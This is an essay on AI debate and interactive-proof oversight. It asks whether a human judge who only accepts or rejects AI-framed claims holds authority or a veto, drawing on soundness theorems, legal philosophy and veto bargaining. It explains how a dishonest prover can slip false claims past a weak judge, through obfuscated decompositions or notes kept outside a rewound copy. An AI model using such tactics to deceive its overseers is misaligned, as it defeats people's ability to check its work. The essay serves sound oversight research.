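# Does a judge who only accepts or rejects AI-framed claims hold authority or just a veto?

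## The judge, the provers and the people who write the rules

In an interactive proof, a powerful party convinces a weaker one that a claim is true, even though the weaker party does not trust the powerful one and could not have settled the matter alone. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 1985 in complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. Since 2018, some AI safety researchers have borrowed it to help people supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too hard for them to check. In one such scheme, called debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge, often a person, decides which one won.

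The judge accepts or rejects claims that AI systems put forward, under rules that someone else wrote. Some people see this as authority over the systems, while others see it as only a veto. They disagree partly about what the words mean and partly about who does what in these procedures.

### Provers and verifiers

Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, an introduction to the field, calls the two parties the prover and the verifier. The prover makes a claim and argues for it. The verifier asks questions, applies a checking procedure, and accepts or rejects the claim. (A person or language model in the verifier's role is usually called a "judge".) Goldreich finds a "distrustful attitude" underneath every proof system, since a verifier who trusted the prover would need no proof. So the prover may lie, and may have unlimited computing power. The verifier may toss coins, but the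 number of steps it takes can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim.

A procedure of this kind needs two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim. Soundness means that no prover, whatever it tries, can get the verifier to accept a false claim, except with a small stated probability called the soundness error. In Goldreich's definition, the verifier always accepts a true claim from the honest prover and rejects a false one with probability at least 1/2. The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* instead requires the verifier to accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3.

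Repetition quickly shrinks even an error of a third or a half. The chapter illustrates this with a taste test. Marla claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours each drink into a cup, choosing at random which goes on the left. Marla then tastes both and says which is which. If she cannot tell them apart, she will still be right half the time. But if they repeat the test 50 times, a guesser will get every round right only about once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts. A perfect score therefore convinces Arthur that the drinks taste different, even if he cannot taste the difference himself.

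If a false claim passes a single run with probability at most *s*, a verifier that accepts only when all *k* runs succeed accepts it with probability at most *s*<sup>*k*</sup>. For *s* = 1/3 and *k* = 20, this bound is about 3 in 10 billion.

That figure assumes that the honest prover never fails a run. If a true claim passes each run with probability only 2/3, a verifier who requires 20 successes out of 20 will accept it about 3 times in 10,000, which makes the procedure useless. *Interactive proofs* solves this by using the majority result. The error still falls exponentially with the number of runs, but more slowly. If a strict majority of 20 runs is enough, a false claim can be accepted nearly 4 times in 100. Somebody has to choose the number of runs and how to combine them, and the strength of the guarantee depends on both.

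The arithmetic also relies on the verifier making new random choices in every run, so that a cheating prover has to get lucky each time. A person who misreads a question the same way every time adds no new randomness, so asking that person 20 times leaves the error roughly unchanged.

Both guarantees start from a claim that has already been chosen. Formally, the claim is the "common input", a string that prover and verifier both receive. Because soundness covers every false claim, the mathematics is the same whoever chose it, but for a question about power, who chose it could matter a great deal. The checking procedure is also set in advance. Goldreich trusts the verifier to protect its own interests by following "the predetermined verification procedure". He doesn't discuss who determined it, and for his purposes he doesn't need to.

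Acceptance and rejection also carry different information. If the verifier accepts, the claim is true, barring the soundness error. If the verifier rejects, this prover has failed to make the case, and completeness guarantees only that an honest and able prover would have succeeded if the claim were true. If Marla walks out after ten cups, Arthur rejects her claim but learns almost nothing about her palate.

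### A debate, step by step

The proposal to supervise AI with two rival provers came from OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two systems see the same question, each states an answer, and they then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. The judge follows instructions in plain language, such as the paper's sample, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal assumes it is harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie, and that this has to be tested in each setting.

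In their example, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them sees no other statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, she ought to lose, since Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

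A judge who likes the sound of Hawaii therefore has no way to choose it. Irving and colleagues expect good play to solve this. As long as the judge can rank any two destinations, Bob can beat any opening except the best by naming somewhere better, so Alice wins only if she opens with the best destination. If the play is good enough, the judge gets the best option, but only the systems can propose it.

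Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, put the game into mathematical form. It runs as follows:

1. A random draw picks a question *x* from a distribution *μ*, which fixes the possible questions and how often each comes up.
2. Debater A answers with a single bit, to claim that the statement in question is true or that it is false.
3. A and B exchange messages in turn, and each message may depend on everything that came before.
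4. The verifier *V* processes the whole exchange and computes a payoff between −1 and 1.
5. A receives that payoff and B receives its negative.

Only A commits to an answer here, and B's job is to contest it. The larger change is to the person's role. In the 2018 game, the human reads the debate and names the winner. In the formal version, *V* is an algorithm that encodes the rules of the debate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that in practice it might consist of prompts and supporting software around a pair of language models. *V* may consult a human-judgement oracle, a formal stand-in for a person's answers to small questions. In the prover-estimator protocol, the set of rules they propose, *V* consults the oracle only in the final round.

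In these results, the word "verifier" covers both the person's answers and the work of the protocol designer, who writes the rules and decides which questions go to the procedure. A theorem that the verifier will not accept false claims therefore applies to the two together. It does not show that the person alone has the power to keep false claims out.

### One narrow fact about a library

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the appeal of debate with an example from software engineering. A company wants to train an AI system to write large pull requests (batches of proposed changes to a program), but having an expert read each one in full would be slow and expensive. Instead, one debater writes the pull request and a second reviews it.

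The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding debater traces through the function on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, claiming that a call to a library (ready-made code that the program relies on) does not behave as the coder says. The coder points to the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the version installed in the production environment, where the program actually runs, differs from the one in the documentation. A human judge can now decide the debate by checking which version is installed, without having read the pull request.

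The judge in this story chose very little and only had to look up one narrow fact. The task came from *μ*, which in practice means from whoever assembled the coding tasks, and the code came from the coding debater. The reviewer mostly determined which fact the judge would check, by picking the function, the input, the step in the trace and finally the library version, although the coder influenced this by relying on a trace and then on the documentation. Which side does this narrowing differs between protocols. The protocol designer set the rule that a version number decides the outcome of the whole pull request.

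Still, the reward depends on the judge's lookup, and eloquence can't change what the judge will find installed. The exchange went down to that level because it had to reach something a person could check.

The judge's ruling on the version doesn't always show whether the pull request is good. If the reviewer is right, the coder's defence has failed at that point. If the reviewer is wrong, the objection has failed, but the judge can conclude that the code as a whole is good only if the reviewer attacked it where it was weakest. Irving and colleagues state the general condition that one line of argument is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments when sufficiently strong opponents have chosen it. The judge can't directly see whether they were strong enough, because a lazy review of flawed code can produce the same transcript as a careful review of flawless code.

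### Agenda-setting, framing and the veto

Agenda-setting means choosing which claims or options come up for decision. Somebody decided that this pull request would go to debate, and that the question would be whether the code is correct. The judge doesn't get to decide whether anyone needs the new feature unless somebody adds that question to the agenda. Framing means choosing how to word, break up and present a claim that is already up for decision. The reviewer could have attacked the same code through another function, or described the same fault as a security problem.

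The library version is a borderline case between framing and agenda-setting. It is one way of presenting a dispute about the code in the pull request, but it is also the only claim the judge sees. This happens whenever a prover breaks a large claim into smaller ones, or subclaims, and only one of them reaches the judge. The distinction is still worth keeping because the two call for different evidence. An experimenter can look for framing effects by showing judges two versions of the same claim, but comparing wordings will not reveal a claim that nobody submitted.

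A veto is the power to block a proposal but not to replace it. A president can use a veto to stop a bill but not to enact a different one. How much this power matters depends on the fallback, which is what happens after a refusal.

Authority is the standing to settle a matter so that the decision binds others, though what else it requires is disputed. A judge who can only answer yes or no may still have authority. A jury, for example, rules only on the charges a prosecutor has brought, but its acquittal binds the prosecutor.

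An interactive proof with a single prover best fits the description of a veto, since the verifier can only accept or reject the claim. The 2018 debate fits less well, because when the two systems give different answers, a judge who rejects one picks the other. The judge therefore replaces the rejected answer, but can choose only between the two answers the systems wrote.

### What the verdict is for

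A verdict can serve as a reward in training or as approval of an action, and the difference affects what a "no" does.

Most work on debate is about training. The judge's verdict becomes a reward, and training adjusts both systems to earn more of it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for ways to do the same job with one prover instead of two. Their example is a language model that learns to write legal contracts. To label a contract as good or bad, someone has to establish that every passage is correct by human standards, and paying a person to read the whole document for one label is unreasonable. They want a procedure that produces a reliable label with very few human judgements.

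Once training is over, the judge may have nothing to do. Irving and colleagues note that the finished system can state its answer without a debate. Even during training, people need not judge most of the debates, because a second model trained to predict human verdicts can judge them instead. People then influence the final answer indirectly, because their verdicts train the second model and its scores are used to train the system that answers.

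Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee that, under certain conditions, the payoffs push debater A towards correct answers on almost all questions drawn from *μ*. They do not claim that the judge can tell who is right on every question, so a single verdict establishes little. This guarantee is weaker than soundness in Goldreich's sense, which covers each false claim separately, and it depends on questions that somebody selected. They also list systematic errors in the human answers among the problems that future protocols need to address.

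The other use of debate is to approve actions. A company could run a debate on each pull request and merge it only if the coding debater wins. Irving and colleagues allow for debates about proposed actions as well as questions. For a system such as a robot, they envisage one debate per action, though here too they would let the debates stop after training. If the debates continue, the judge has a literal veto, because a "no" stops the action.

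In training, a judge's "no" lowers the system's score rather than blocking its output, and the system produces something different the next time. This is closer to a teacher's mark than to a president's veto, and it may give the judge more influence, since marks affect what the pupil hands in later. Irving and colleagues observe that the behaviour of imperfectly trained debaters will depend critically on the judge and the judge's instructions, particularly on how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with hearing a flaw exposed. A judge who rewards fault-finding will tend to get systems that find faults, and whoever wrote the judge's instructions shares that influence.

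There are three views about who holds power in these arrangements. The first is that soundness makes the judge's verdict authoritative, because even the strongest prover can almost never get a false claim past the judge. The second is that the judge holds only a veto, since the provers choose and frame the claims and the judge can only accept or reject them. The third is that power lies with the protocol's designers, who decide which questions come up, what the provers may say and what reward each verdict earns.

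## The case that a sound verdict is authoritative

The argument for the judge's authority starts from a mathematical guarantee and ends with a claim about whom people should obey. It goes like this:

1. Under a sound protocol, no strategy lets a prover get a false claim accepted, except with a small probability. Wording an argument, ordering it and breaking it into subclaims are all parts of a prover's strategy, so framing doesn't help a liar.
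2. What makes a claim true is how people would answer a set of small questions about it. The judge therefore applies a human standard, which the provers cannot change.
3. So when the judge accepts a claim, the human would have reached the same conclusion alone, given far more time.
4. A ruling binds people if they do better by following it than by trusting their own unaided judgement, and it can bind them even if somebody else chose the question.

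If all of this is right, the judge loses nothing that matters when the provers control the framing. Computer scientists have proved several versions of the soundness guarantee, each with its own assumptions. The claim about what makes a ruling binding comes from the philosophy of law, and no theorem supports it.

### Truth by human standards

Chen and colleagues took their contract-writing example from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), where the language model may also draft laws. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, and human judgement is the only standard for whether a draft is correct.

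Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent such a task as a set of instructions plus the human-judgement oracle. For a contract, the instructions might be to ask a person whether each passage says what the parties meant, and to accept the contract only if every answer is yes. Nobody carries out these instructions in full, because a long contract could need thousands of answers. Still, the full procedure would have a definite result, and in the theorems a claim is true if it matches that result.

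Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, two competing provers can establish that outcome with a constant number of human answers, however long the contract is. As they put it, if extremely extensive human reflection could verify a solution, a constant amount of human judgement can too.

In this model, real people answer the verifier's questions. The provers work from their own predictions of what people would say, and they can lie about those predictions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues insist on real people at the end because they want the trained systems to make decisions that humans would agree with. A prover can influence which question a person is asked, but the person still answers it.

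The phrase "given far more time" is a little misleading, though. A person who spends a month on a contract learns from it, and by the third week may read clause 4 differently, but the oracle's answer to each question doesn't depend on the earlier ones. So the verdict predicts the result of combining a very large number of fresh, small judgements by rules, which may differ from what one person would think after long reflection.

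The verdict is also only as good as those small judgements. If people consistently misread a certain kind of clause, a contract full of such clauses can count as correct, and soundness doesn't prevent this. A defender of the judge's authority can accept this, because they claim that the human standard decides, even if it is mistaken. These theorems also apply only when the models can write out an argument that careful people could have checked, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a key limitation.

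### How a weak judge can settle a long argument

In the first soundness result for debate, Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge under whom the best play by both debaters leads to the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. It includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

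The judge can settle harder questions when the debate has more turns. Alone, the judge can answer only easy questions. If one prover may offer a statement for the judge to check, the judge can also settle questions whose answers have short proofs. If a second prover may reply, the judge can settle whether some statement survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another layer, and if longer questions get longer debates, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

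Irving and colleagues illustrate this with an example about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes up to a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count that far but can add and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many of the primes lie below 500,000. If she gives the true figure, 41,538, she is committed to 36,962 primes in the upper half, where there are actually 36,960. Bob points to the upper half. Alice has to split it in turn, and Bob again points to a part where her count is false. After about 20 splits, a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

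Alice can choose where to hide an error, but she can't get rid of it. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the same is true each time a wrong half is split. An honest and able Bob can therefore lead the judge to a number that exposes the error, however Alice frames the count.

A debate is sound against any strategy one debater might use, but only if the other, like Bob, plays honestly. If neither debater tries to expose the false count, the judge will never reach the number that matters. Irving and colleagues also assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. They call these results "analogies only", since they don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

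Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. They represent the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads the name of the gate, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs, and checks whether the gate would produce that output from those inputs.

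Naming one gate out of *m* takes log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits, so the judge reads log<sub>2</sub> *m* + 3 bits. For a circuit of about a billion gates, this comes to 33 bits. Alice can also carry out the judge's own checking procedure this way, while Bob looks for a mistake in it. Using this method, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if an efficient debate can settle a question of length *n*, the judge needs to read only *O*(log *n*) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log *n*. The judge can't read much less, because any function that depends on all *n* bits of its input requires the judge to read at least about log *n* bits.

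The best answer to the complaint that the judge sees only what the provers choose to show is probably that the judge loses nothing by letting Bob choose which gate to check. If Alice's computation is right, every gate passes, so Bob's choice can't harm her. If her final output is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, and an honest Bob will point to it.

The result still assumes that the provers are all-powerful and that one of them is honest. It also counts bits, which is a poor measure of human effort, since a person may need an hour to decide a question whose answer is a single bit.

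### Flaws that neither debater can find

When the provers have limited computing power, a misleading breakdown can get a false claim accepted. In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a number *x* that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into intervals and claims that none contains a factor of *x*.

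Both debaters know Alice is wrong, because a fast test shows that *x* is not prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no one knows a fast way to find them. Bob has to choose an interval without knowing where a factor lies. He will almost certainly choose one that contains no factor, Alice will divide it again, and the judge will end up checking a small claim that is true. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments with debate.

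The PSPACE theorem still holds, since an all-powerful Bob could factor *x*. But framing can defeat the older protocols when the AI systems have limits, as real ones do. So the first step of the argument for authority depends on which protocol the judge uses.

The 2024 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by making the prover write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. An honest prover needs only slightly more computation than solving the task requires, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. For a large pull request, however, the prover would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

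Prover-estimator debate allows the argument to stay short. Alice still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob no longer has to say which one is false. He gives probabilities instead:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each combination of them is to be true.
3. Alice says whether Bob's previous estimate was too high, too low or about right. If his new estimates don't fit with the old one and she has named the direction of the error, she earns a reward in proportion to its size.
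4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on that.
5. In the last round, they compare Bob's estimate with a human answer.

Suppose that exactly one of 100 subclaims is false and that neither debater, Alice or Bob, can tell which. Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one to continue with, and the one she picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she earns very little. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by about one part in 10,000. In the product-of-two-primes example, Bob can say that there is a factor somewhere without having to say where.

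The theorem compares the payoffs of honest and dishonest provers. An honest prover with a suitable argument has an expected payoff of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> on almost all questions, where *d* is the depth of the breakdown and *ρ* measures how delicate the argument is. If a prover answers only a fraction *p* of the questions correctly, a good enough estimator can limit its average payoff to at most *p*/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *η*, where *η* is an error term that shrinks as the estimator does more computing.

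When *ρ* = 2 and *d* = 3, the honest prover earns at least 1/16, or 0.0625, while a prover that is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.05 plus *η*. The honest prover is therefore guaranteed to earn more as long as *η* is below 0.0125. If *ρ* is 4, the gap is 16 times smaller, so *η* must be 16 times smaller too. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/*η*<sup>2</sup>, so it becomes 256 times larger.

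The suitable arguments are the stable ones, in which small doubts about the subclaims cause only proportionately small doubts about the conclusion. An argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion has at most a *ρ*% chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so the claim is stable with *ρ* = 4. A chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be right has *ρ* = 1,000, so a 0.1% chance of error in each step is enough to leave the conclusion without any guarantee.

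Completeness requires stability but soundness doesn't, so the honest prover loses if every efficient way of breaking down a true claim is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety, and say it is unavoidable because the protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments of this kind. They changed the definition of stability after finding an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.

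The judge's acceptance therefore keeps most of its authority, but a rejection loses some, because a rejected claim may be false or may be true with only a delicate argument behind it. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so a prover that is right on 99% of them could be wrong on every question of some rare type. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) allows for such errors. It sets out four key claims that a developer would need to support before calling a debate-trained system safe: the system has become good at debate, good debating implies that it is mostly honest, its honesty will last after training, and it will work in a setting that can tolerate some errors. The soundness theorems mainly support the link between good debating and honesty.

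### Doing without a truthful debater

Chen and colleagues think the assumption of a truthful debater is especially worrying, and the soundness of their single-prover proofs doesn't depend on it. These proofs therefore fit the first step of the argument for authority much better than debate does.

There was a good reason to use two provers, however. Single-prover proofs can also settle everything in PSPACE, but that classical theorem fails once the computation includes an oracle. Human judgement has to be treated as an oracle because nobody can write it down as a mathematical formula. According to Chen and colleagues, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no efficient single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle. If the result depends on all of a million oracle answers, a verifier who skips even one might miss an answer that changes the result.

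Chen and colleagues therefore mainly study robust computations. A computation is *ε*-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers change. To pass off a false result, a prover has to lie about more than that fraction of the answers, so the verifier can catch the prover with spot checks. If *ε* is 10%, 50 random checks will miss every lie only about once in 200 attempts.

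The prover must fix its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. In the most efficient version for robust computations, it does this by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of them all. This gives computational soundness, which holds only against provers with realistic amounts of computing power. Other versions use no cryptography and have statistical soundness, which holds even against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier does more work.

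In these protocols, random draws decide which of the small questions the human answers, whereas the debaters made that choice in the debates about primes and circuits. The provers therefore have less control over what the human sees, although someone other than the human still supplies the claim.

Requiring robustness excludes some important cases, but Chen and colleagues argue that the requirement is natural for human judgement, since people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would mean little. It is a separate question whether human mistakes are as few and as scattered as this requires. Chen and colleagues also suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

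But if a contract has 1,000 passages, one of them bad, and every passage must be good, changing one answer in 1,000 changes the result. If five people judge each passage and the majority decides, changing three answers in 5,000 is enough, an even smaller fraction. Redundancy protects against occasional mistakes by individual readers, but it can't make a brittle rule robust. To find the bad passage, the verifier needs either many spot checks or a rival prover who points to it. The choice between debate and single-prover proofs is therefore partly between trusting that one AI system will be truthful and giving up on claims that depend on a single detail.

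*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the verifier's work by having the verifier control the machine on which the prover runs. After the prover works out its full list of answers, the verifier saves a copy of the prover's state. The verifier asks about one entry, restores the saved copy, and asks about another. The restored prover has no record of the earlier questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. This method replaces the cryptographic fingerprint, and soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

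The guarantee fails if the prover can keep notes outside the saved copy, because the verifier doesn't rewind them. Soundness therefore depends on whoever secures the machine as well as on the mathematics.

### What the MNIST test measured

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was the same kind of weak judge that Irving and colleagues used in 2018, a program that guesses the digit from only six pixels. They showed it many random sets of six pixels from the same image. The claim to verify was that most of its guesses were for a particular digit.

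The number of guesses ranged from 2<sup>8</sup> (256) to 2<sup>26</sup> (about 67 million). At every size, the verifier's median number of oracle queries was between 74 and 80, typically about 76. At the largest size, a full count would need 840,000 times as many. Evaluating the largest circuit directly took about eight times as long as the verifier's work. The chance of accepting a false result was below 2<sup>−40</sup>, about one in a trillion.

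The number of checks barely changed because it depends not on size but on robustness, the share of guesses somebody would have to change to alter the result. In the median image, that share is 30 to 32%. At 30%, it takes 80 random checks to bring the chance of missing every lie below 2<sup>−41</sup>, and at 32% it takes 74.

The test shows that the protocol runs and what resources it needs, but not that human judgement is robust, because Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the small version of the computation was at least 12.5% robust and gave the right digit. They also point out that for a simple majority like this one, the verifier could have estimated the result without a prover by sampling about as many guesses itself. The protocol is useful for computations that process the answers further or use earlier answers to choose later questions, none of which they tested. The runs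 they report used honest provers, so the proof, not the experiment, supports the claim about catching cheats.

The example also illustrates the point about human standards. The six-pixel program guesses correctly only 59.4% of the time. If most of its guesses for some image were wrong, a sound proof would establish that the majority favours the wrong digit. In the 2018 experiment, Irving and colleagues had two systems argue over which digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal pixels to the judge. The judge's accuracy was 88.9% when the rivals chose the pixels, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random.

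### Raz's arbitrator

Even a perfect soundness theorem would show only that accepted claims are true. Weather forecasters who are right 99% of the time give people an excellent reason to take an umbrella when they forecast rain, but they have no right to order anyone to take one. The argument also needs an account of authority that explains why a reliable verdict is binding.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed an account of authority that seems to fit, notably in *Authority, Law, and Morality* (1985). He explained it through an arbitrator, who settles a dispute between two others. The blog post *Raz and argument from authority part one* (2013) gives an everyday example. The writer wants quiet in the evenings to work, and his neighbour Paul wants loud music to unwind. When the argument turns unpleasant, they agree to let an arbitrator decide.

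According to Raz, the arbitrator's ruling should rest on the reasons that already applied to the two neighbours, such as the need to work and the need to relax. The ruling also replaces those reasons when the neighbours decide what to do, which Raz called pre-emption. If the arbitrator rules that the music must stop at ten, Paul can't weigh the ruling against his need to unwind and carry on until eleven, because the arbitrator has already taken that need into account.

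The neighbours decided what to quarrel about, which complaints to make and when to ask the arbitrator for help, but the arbitrator's ruling still settles the matter for both of them. If Raz is right about such cases, authority does not require control of the agenda.

The strongest version of the case for the judge's authority rests on Raz's general test for authority, the normal justification thesis. Roughly, the thesis is that one person normally has authority over another if the other would act better, by the reasons that apply to them, by following the first person's directives than by weighing those reasons alone. Suppose a manager has to decide whether to merge a large pull request, and the manager's own impression is wrong one time in three while the judge's verdict is wrong one time in a hundred. A manager who overrules the verdict whenever the two disagree will be wrong one time in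 three, just as if there had been no verdict. The manager does better by following the verdict than by reopening the question, and a soundness theorem is the kind of evidence that could establish this.

Raz also limited what a ruling replaces. The parties may disregard it if the arbitrator was drunk or had taken a bribe, or if important new evidence turns up. The ruling also can't replace reasons that the arbitrator wasn't asked to consider. A decision about evening music leaves open whether Paul may keep a dog. Likewise, a verdict that the code is correct gives the manager no reason to stop asking whether anyone needs the new feature. The judge can have authority without choosing the question, but that authority covers only the question asked.

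### Courts that decide only what the parties bring

American courts apply the same idea under the principle of party presentation. The parties decide which issues to raise, and the court rules on those. Two Supreme Court cases show how seriously judges take this principle.

In *Greenlaw v. United States* (2008), Michael Greenlaw had appealed his 442-month sentence for drug and firearms offences, arguing that it was too long. The appeals court disagreed and found that a legal mistake by the trial judge had made the sentence 15 years too short. It added the 15 years, although the government had not appealed. The Supreme Court held that the appeals court should not have done so, because no one had asked for a longer sentence.

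*United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020) concerned an immigration consultant convicted under a law against encouraging people to stay in the country illegally. The appeals judges invited outside organisations to argue a broader constitutional objection than the one her lawyers had made, and then struck the law down on that basis. The Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back, since the judges had in effect taken over the case from the parties. It added that the principle isn't ironclad and that courts may sometimes raise a point themselves. (The Supreme Court itself chooses most of the cases it hears.)

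These courts plainly had authority over the people in front of them, even though others had chosen the questions. The Supreme Court treated the courts' attempts to go beyond those questions as overreach. So the cases support the claim that a judge can have authority without choosing the question. But a judge limited in this way may have to leave a known mistake in place, as the appeals court did in *Greenlaw*.

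That drawback is easier to accept in a courtroom than in an AI debate. The government had lawyers, knew about the short sentence and could have appealed. Party presentation works fairly well when everyone with something at stake is represented, and a civil judgment generally binds only those who had the chance to be. When two AI systems debate a pull request, nobody represents the users who will have to live with the new feature. Both debaters earn their rewards by arguing about the code, so neither has a reason to speak for those users.

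A court also does more than accept or reject. Judges ask questions, interpret the law for themselves and explain their decisions. The two cases therefore show only that someone can have authority without controlling the agenda, not that the power to say yes or no is enough for authority.

### Whether the arbitrator's standing comes from consent

An arbitrator's ruling binds the two neighbours because they agreed that it would. A stranger who heard the music and proposed a fair solution would bind nobody. Raz includes the agreement in his description of the case, but he used the arbitrator mainly to explain how a ruling changes people's reasons, rather than how the arbitrator got the power to make one.

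AI debaters don't agree to anything in this sense, but they may not need to. Training changes their behaviour whether or not the verdict gives them a reason to obey. The verdict might instead change what the manager, the company and the users have reason to do. If the company has adopted a rule to merge code only when the coding debater wins, it has agreed to the procedure much as the neighbours did. That agreement doesn't extend to users or anyone else outside the company.

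Defenders could instead rely on the normal justification thesis alone, which requires only that people do better by following the verdict, not that they consent to it. But Himma, in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to Tell Me What to Do*, argues that the thesis fails both as an individual's reason to accept an authority and as a test of a state's legitimacy. Vinx (2007), in *Authority, Arbitration and the Claims of the Law*, argues that it can't explain how the law could claim an arbitrator's kind of authority. *The Arbitration Conception of Authority, Law as Integrity and Normative Positivism* goes further, treating the arbitrator as a rival to Raz's model and a better guide to how legal authority works.

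The neighbours' case shows that an arbitrator's ruling can be binding even if the arbitrator is no more reliable than the person bound by it. Suppose the arbitrator is no better than Paul at judging how loud is too loud, and gets it slightly wrong. Paul still has to turn the music down, because he agreed to and because the quarrel has to end somehow. So an argument that bases the judge's authority on soundness gets little support from the arbitrator's case, where rulings bind for other reasons.

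In *The Problem of Authority*, where Raz revises and defends his earlier account, he pairs the test of doing better with a second condition, that getting the matter right is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would accept this for the version number of a software library, but far fewer would accept it for the content of a new law, even though drafting laws is one of the uses Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind for debate.

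Courts offer the best reply to the objection from consent. Greenlaw never agreed to his prosecution, but the ruling on his appeal still bound him. The court's standing came from the Constitution and statutes, which also set what it could hear and what effect its decision had. A judge in an AI protocol could have similar standing if a company's rules or a law made the verdict final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes authority that people generally obey, because many of them think it legitimate, from authority that is legitimate. A company can create the first kind by writing the verdict into its merge rules. Soundness helps show that people would be right to follow those rules, but someone other than the judge has to write them.

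## The case that accepting or rejecting is only a veto

Those who call the judge's power a veto argue that the judge decides very little, because someone else has written the proposal. A president's veto also binds people, so they can grant that the judge's verdict is final, and even that it is never wrong.

### The power to ordain and the power to prevent

Montesquieu drew this distinction in the eighteenth century when he described the English constitution in *Spirit of Laws*. An early English translation uses the terms "power of resolving" and "power of rejecting". Resolving means making a rule or amending someone else's, while rejecting means annulling someone else's rule, as the tribunes could in ancient Rome.

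Someone who can reject a rule can also approve it, but Montesquieu held that approving is not an additional power. Approval, he wrote, is "no more than a declaration" that the holder won't use the power of rejecting. If he was right, a judge who accepts a prover's proposal contributes nothing to it beyond choosing not to reject it.

Montesquieu thought the power to reject was worth having. He wanted the monarch to be able to reject legislation, because an executive that couldn't block laws would soon lose its own powers. On tax laws, he gave the hereditary nobles only this power, because he expected them to serve their own interests if they could write the rules.

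Montesquieu thought even less of the power of courts. He called judges "the mouth that pronounces the words of the law" and ranked their power as next to nothing beside the legislative and executive powers. His description fits a person in a formal debate protocol, who answers one narrow question under fixed rules, much better than it fits the American courts that decided *Greenlaw* and *Sineneng-Smith*, which interpret the law for themselves.

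### One proposer, one judge and a fallback

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows how much voters lose in a referendum by having only the power to reject, which Montesquieu's distinction doesn't show. Officials propose a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback takes effect, usually one the law sets in advance. Later work often replaces the voters with a single person. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) describes the model with one player who proposes and another who either accepts or keeps the status quo.

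Suppose a company has to decide what percentage of its pull requests to merge without a person reading them. An AI system proposes a figure, and a judge accepts or rejects it. Call the judge's ideal figure *v*, the fallback *q* and the figure that earns the AI system the most *s*, where *q* < *v* < *s*.

1. The judge cares only about how far the result is from *v*, and minds a miss above as much as an equal miss below.
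2. Rejection leaves the result *v* − *q* away from the ideal. The judge therefore accepts any figure that is no further away than that, which means anything from *q* to 2*v* − *q*.
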